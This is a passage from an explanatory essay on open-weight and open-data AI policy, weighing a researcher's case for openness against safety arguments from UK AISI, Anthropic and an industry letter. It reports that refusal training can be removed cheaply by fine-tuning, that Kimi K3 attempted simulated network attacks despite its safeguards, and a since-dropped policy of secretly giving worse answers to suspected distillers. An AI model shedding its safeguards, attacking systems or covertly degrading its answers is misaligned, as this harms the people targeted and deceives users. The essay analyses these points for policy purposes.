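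But Ai2 also trained Olmo 3 on the output of models whose training data is closed. QwQ-32B and R1 generated many of its training examples, and Ai2 used other Qwen models in a later stage. People can read all of Olmo 3's training data, but they can't reproduce the models that generated part of it. Even a fully open model is therefore only somewhat less dependent on closed-data models than OpenThinker3 is.

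It is also much more expensive to repeat. Ai2 needed 56 days on 1,024 GPUs to train the 32B version, which it prices at $2.75 million. One of the 100 experiments on agent data took 160 GPU-hours, which many university groups could manage. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, describes five newer fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. It reports that pretraining the smallest takes about a day on eight GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours on newer chips. Ai2 released the training data and 1,707 snapshots with the models. A university group could now change the pretraining data of a small model using about as much compute as the OpenThoughts teams used to change post-training data. The DataComp-LM results give some reason to expect that the group's findings would also apply at 7 billion weights, though they don't go beyond that size.

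## How does his case compare with the safety case for restricting open weights?

The safety case starts from the fact that nobody can take a model back once its weights are public. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block requests, ban customers and switch the model off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Copies can then run on private machines where nobody can monitor them.

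A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but others can then remove the refusals with further training, which UK AISI describes as quick and cheap. Dimakis's August 2025 post on LoRA was about a related weakness.

The argument depends on what open models can do, since none of this matters much for a model that can't do anything dangerous. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as good at cyberattacks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. That gap, which the institute sees as time for defenders to prepare, is shorter than the six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

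In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average and all 32 in one of ten attempts, while the best US models averaged 28.5 steps. In 41 tests on part of the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models managed about 20 times. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. No one was defending the simulated network, so these results are little evidence of how K3 would perform against well-protected companies.

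The evidence on biology mostly concerns AI in general. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. That is a reason to worry about any capable model, especially one whose developer can no longer control who uses it.

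### What Anthropic is asking for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban on business use would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

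His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Publishing model weights doesn't affect that risk. His second concern is misuse and badly aligned models, and he thinks open weights may increase those risks. He asks for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

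Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from restrictions on free competitors, although Amodei denies that this is his aim. The statement also doesn't say what should happen when a model fails a test. The developer of a closed model could add monitoring and try again, but that may not be possible with open weights, so a binding testing rule could keep the most capable open-weight models from being published. That would still be far narrower than a ban on all open-weight models.

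### The post on concentrated power

On 4 July 2026, Dimakis posted a passage from an essay by Andy Konwinski, adding one sentence of his own. In the passage, Konwinski likens open science to democracy, which he writes is "built on a profound skepticism of concentrated power".

Konwinski co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity. He is spending $100 million of his own money on open research through the Laude Institute, according to *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026).

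Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and says the instinct to centralise access "can seem reasonable". But he objects that centralising access lets a few private companies decide who may work on the best models and what research they may do. He thinks this is bad for safety too, because safety depends on many people finding and correcting mistakes.

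His remedy is a "research commons", which would give researchers from many institutions large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. He rejects "openness at all costs". The essay never mentions weights or asks anyone to publish training data, so quoting it doesn't commit Dimakis to releasing every model's weights. The essay does fit with Dimakis's October 2025 remark about oligopoly.

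Dimakis does not appear to have replied publicly to the misuse argument or taken a position on a specific law. He is not on an archived list of people who asked California's governor to veto SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest models. Bespoke Labs is not among the companies that signed the industry letter of July 2026. Neither absence shows a position, since people have many reasons for not signing a letter.

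### The industry's safety arguments

The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out on 24 July and had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the letter and that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign it.

The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine. It adds that closed models can also be breached or fail unnoticed, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

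Amodei agrees with much of the letter on competition and customers' control, but disputes two of its safety claims. He doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he thinks attackers could move quickly, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute.

The claim about defenders is more convincing for software, where they can use a model to find a flaw and then patch it. But the best closed models are still ahead, so defenders who can use them don't need open weights to keep up with attackers who lack access to them. Open weights matter more to defenders who can't afford closed models or can't send confidential code to another company. In UK AISI's tests, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with a leading closed model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, though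 attackers would save the same amount.

A recent case illustrates the point about single points of failure. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The safety case treats the power to withdraw a model as an advantage, but here the withdrawal cut off legitimate users worldwide overnight. Someone running downloaded weights would have kept access.

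Less of the letter is about data. It calls for the government to invest in shared datasets, which is close to what Dimakis wants, but not for its signatories to publish their own. James Landay told Stanford HAI that he agreed with the instinct behind the letter but thought open weights alone didn't go far enough.

### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

Both sides need some way to judge a release's marginal risk, which is the harm it would add beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* applied this idea to gpt-oss, the open-weight model the company released in August 2025. OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might, and compared the result with other open and closed models. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3,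 a closed model that was below the company's threshold for high biological risk.

How much Kimi K3 adds depends heavily on which models it is compared with. It seems to add little next to the best closed models, but CAISI and UK AISI tested the US models with some of their safeguards off, and the public doesn't get those versions. For someone whom a closed model would refuse or report, the realistic alternative to K3 is an older open model. K3 showed a real but not dramatic improvement over one such model, GLM-5.2, reaching step 17 rather than step 11 on the simulated network and scoring 32 percent rather than 24 percent on the browser tests.

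Comparing each release only with the previous open model can miss a large increase in capability that builds up through small ones, because no single release looks dangerous. A fixed limit on model capabilities avoids this, and mandatory testing could enforce one. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is a reasonable safeguard against speculation, but for biological weapons it could mean waiting too long.

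Dimakis doesn't discuss marginal risk in his posts on openness. His releases probably pose little of it, since they are small models trained largely on mathematics and code, and stronger open models were already available.

### What should stay out of open data?

Most of this dispute is about weights, but some of the best research on making open weights safer is about training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it was not trained on dangerous material. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights, mostly on text from DCLM, the pretraining dataset that Dimakis helped build. For some of the models, they first removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents, many of them presumably harmless.

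The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to biological threats, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, and filtering doesn't seem to prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. The tests were also multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless material, so they fall far short of measuring whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

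Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for ten thousand steps would cost less than $100. The data costs more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection they used for their attacks, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to create. So the protection comes largely from the difficulty of getting good data on the dangerous subject.

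Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The largest filtered model was clearly worse on viral proteins and about as good as before on others. But it recovered almost completely when they trained it on the missing sequences, which are easy to get. The computing cost about $80 at most.

Open data conflicts with the safety of open weights when someone publishes a well-organised collection of hazardous text, because this weakens the protection of every model whose developers filtered that text out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed. The text was already public in DCLM, but they avoided giving anyone a ready-made collection.

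A developer can filter its data and still publish everything the model was trained on, which narrows the conflict. The model would still be fully open, because the removed text was never used in training. Publishing the rest would also help safety, because outsiders could check what the filter had missed. O'Brien and colleagues complain that several leading developers mention filtering their data but none gives precise details. Researchers who want to study the filter's effects would still need the removed text, which a developer could share with them privately.

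### The dispute over distillation

Dimakis's reasoning datasets consist mostly of another model's worked answers, so he has a direct stake in any rules on distillation.

Amodei objects to distillation on an industrial scale, which he says lets Chinese companies get within a few months of the best US models with far fewer chips. The letter defends distillation as a widely used technique. It accepts that unlawful copying from closed models is a legitimate concern, but calls for targeted legal and commercial measures against it. Amodei says he agrees. His line between ordinary use and unlawful copying may still differ from the letter's.

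In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi explains that whether the distillation accusations are true matters for money as well as security. If they are true, open models partly rely on research that closed companies paid for. He also notes that some people doubt them, because of the timing and because distillation may not work well enough to explain the results.

The OpenThoughts teacher models, R1 and QwQ-32B, both have public weights, so the team didn't need to extract reasoning examples from a closed service. A rule against copying closed models would therefore have had very little direct effect on the project. It could still hurt the project indirectly if open models such as R1 get some of their quality from closed ones, as OpenAI suspected.

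Technical defences can also affect researchers who have done nothing wrong. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. A researcher could then unknowingly publish a dataset full of deliberately poor answers. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had added other defences, including limits on editing earlier parts of a conversation, which make it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

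### Which restrictions would hinder his research?

A ban on Chinese open-weight models would do the most damage if it covered universities. The best teacher models in his team's experiments, R1, QwQ-32B and GLM-4.7, are all Chinese, and so are the Qwen models that most of the student models started from. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

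Limits on only the most capable weights would affect research like OpenThoughts much less than broader limits would. The student models in the OpenThoughts experiments had between 7 and 32 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion. A testing rule that exempted less capable models would still allow those experiments, and researchers could keep publishing the data. They might lose access to the strongest new teacher models, but stronger models often weren't better teachers in the team's experiments. Someone could therefore consistently support both open data for small models and limits on the most capable weights. It is unknown whether Dimakis would accept such limits.

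Size alone would be a poor basis for restrictions, however, because some of the small, specialised models he favours could be dangerous in biology. BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 23 percent of the best biological AI tools have high potential for misuse and that most of those are fully open. Only 3 percent of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. A sensible rule would be based on what a model can do, including in narrow fields.

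Good data can also help people train larger models, as the DataComp-LM results suggest. Open data for training command-line agents might eventually make large open models better at cyberattacks as well as ordinary programming. This is a reason to examine some kinds of data more closely, but a weak reason to restrict data in general. The companies that can afford to train the largest models can also make their own data, and a test before release would still apply to the finished model.

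US policy on open-weight models is unsettled. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported that a voluntary government review would exempt lower-cost open models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). A Senate draft would go further, letting the federal government block unsafe models and overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was lobbying to keep open-weight models available (*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach instead of a simple choice between open and closed.

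Even a well-designed limit on open weights would not address Konwinski's main complaint. A research commons could give academics access to the most capable models without publishing the weights, which would meet most of the safety concerns. But somebody would still have to decide who gets access, and Konwinski doesn't trust a handful of companies to do it.
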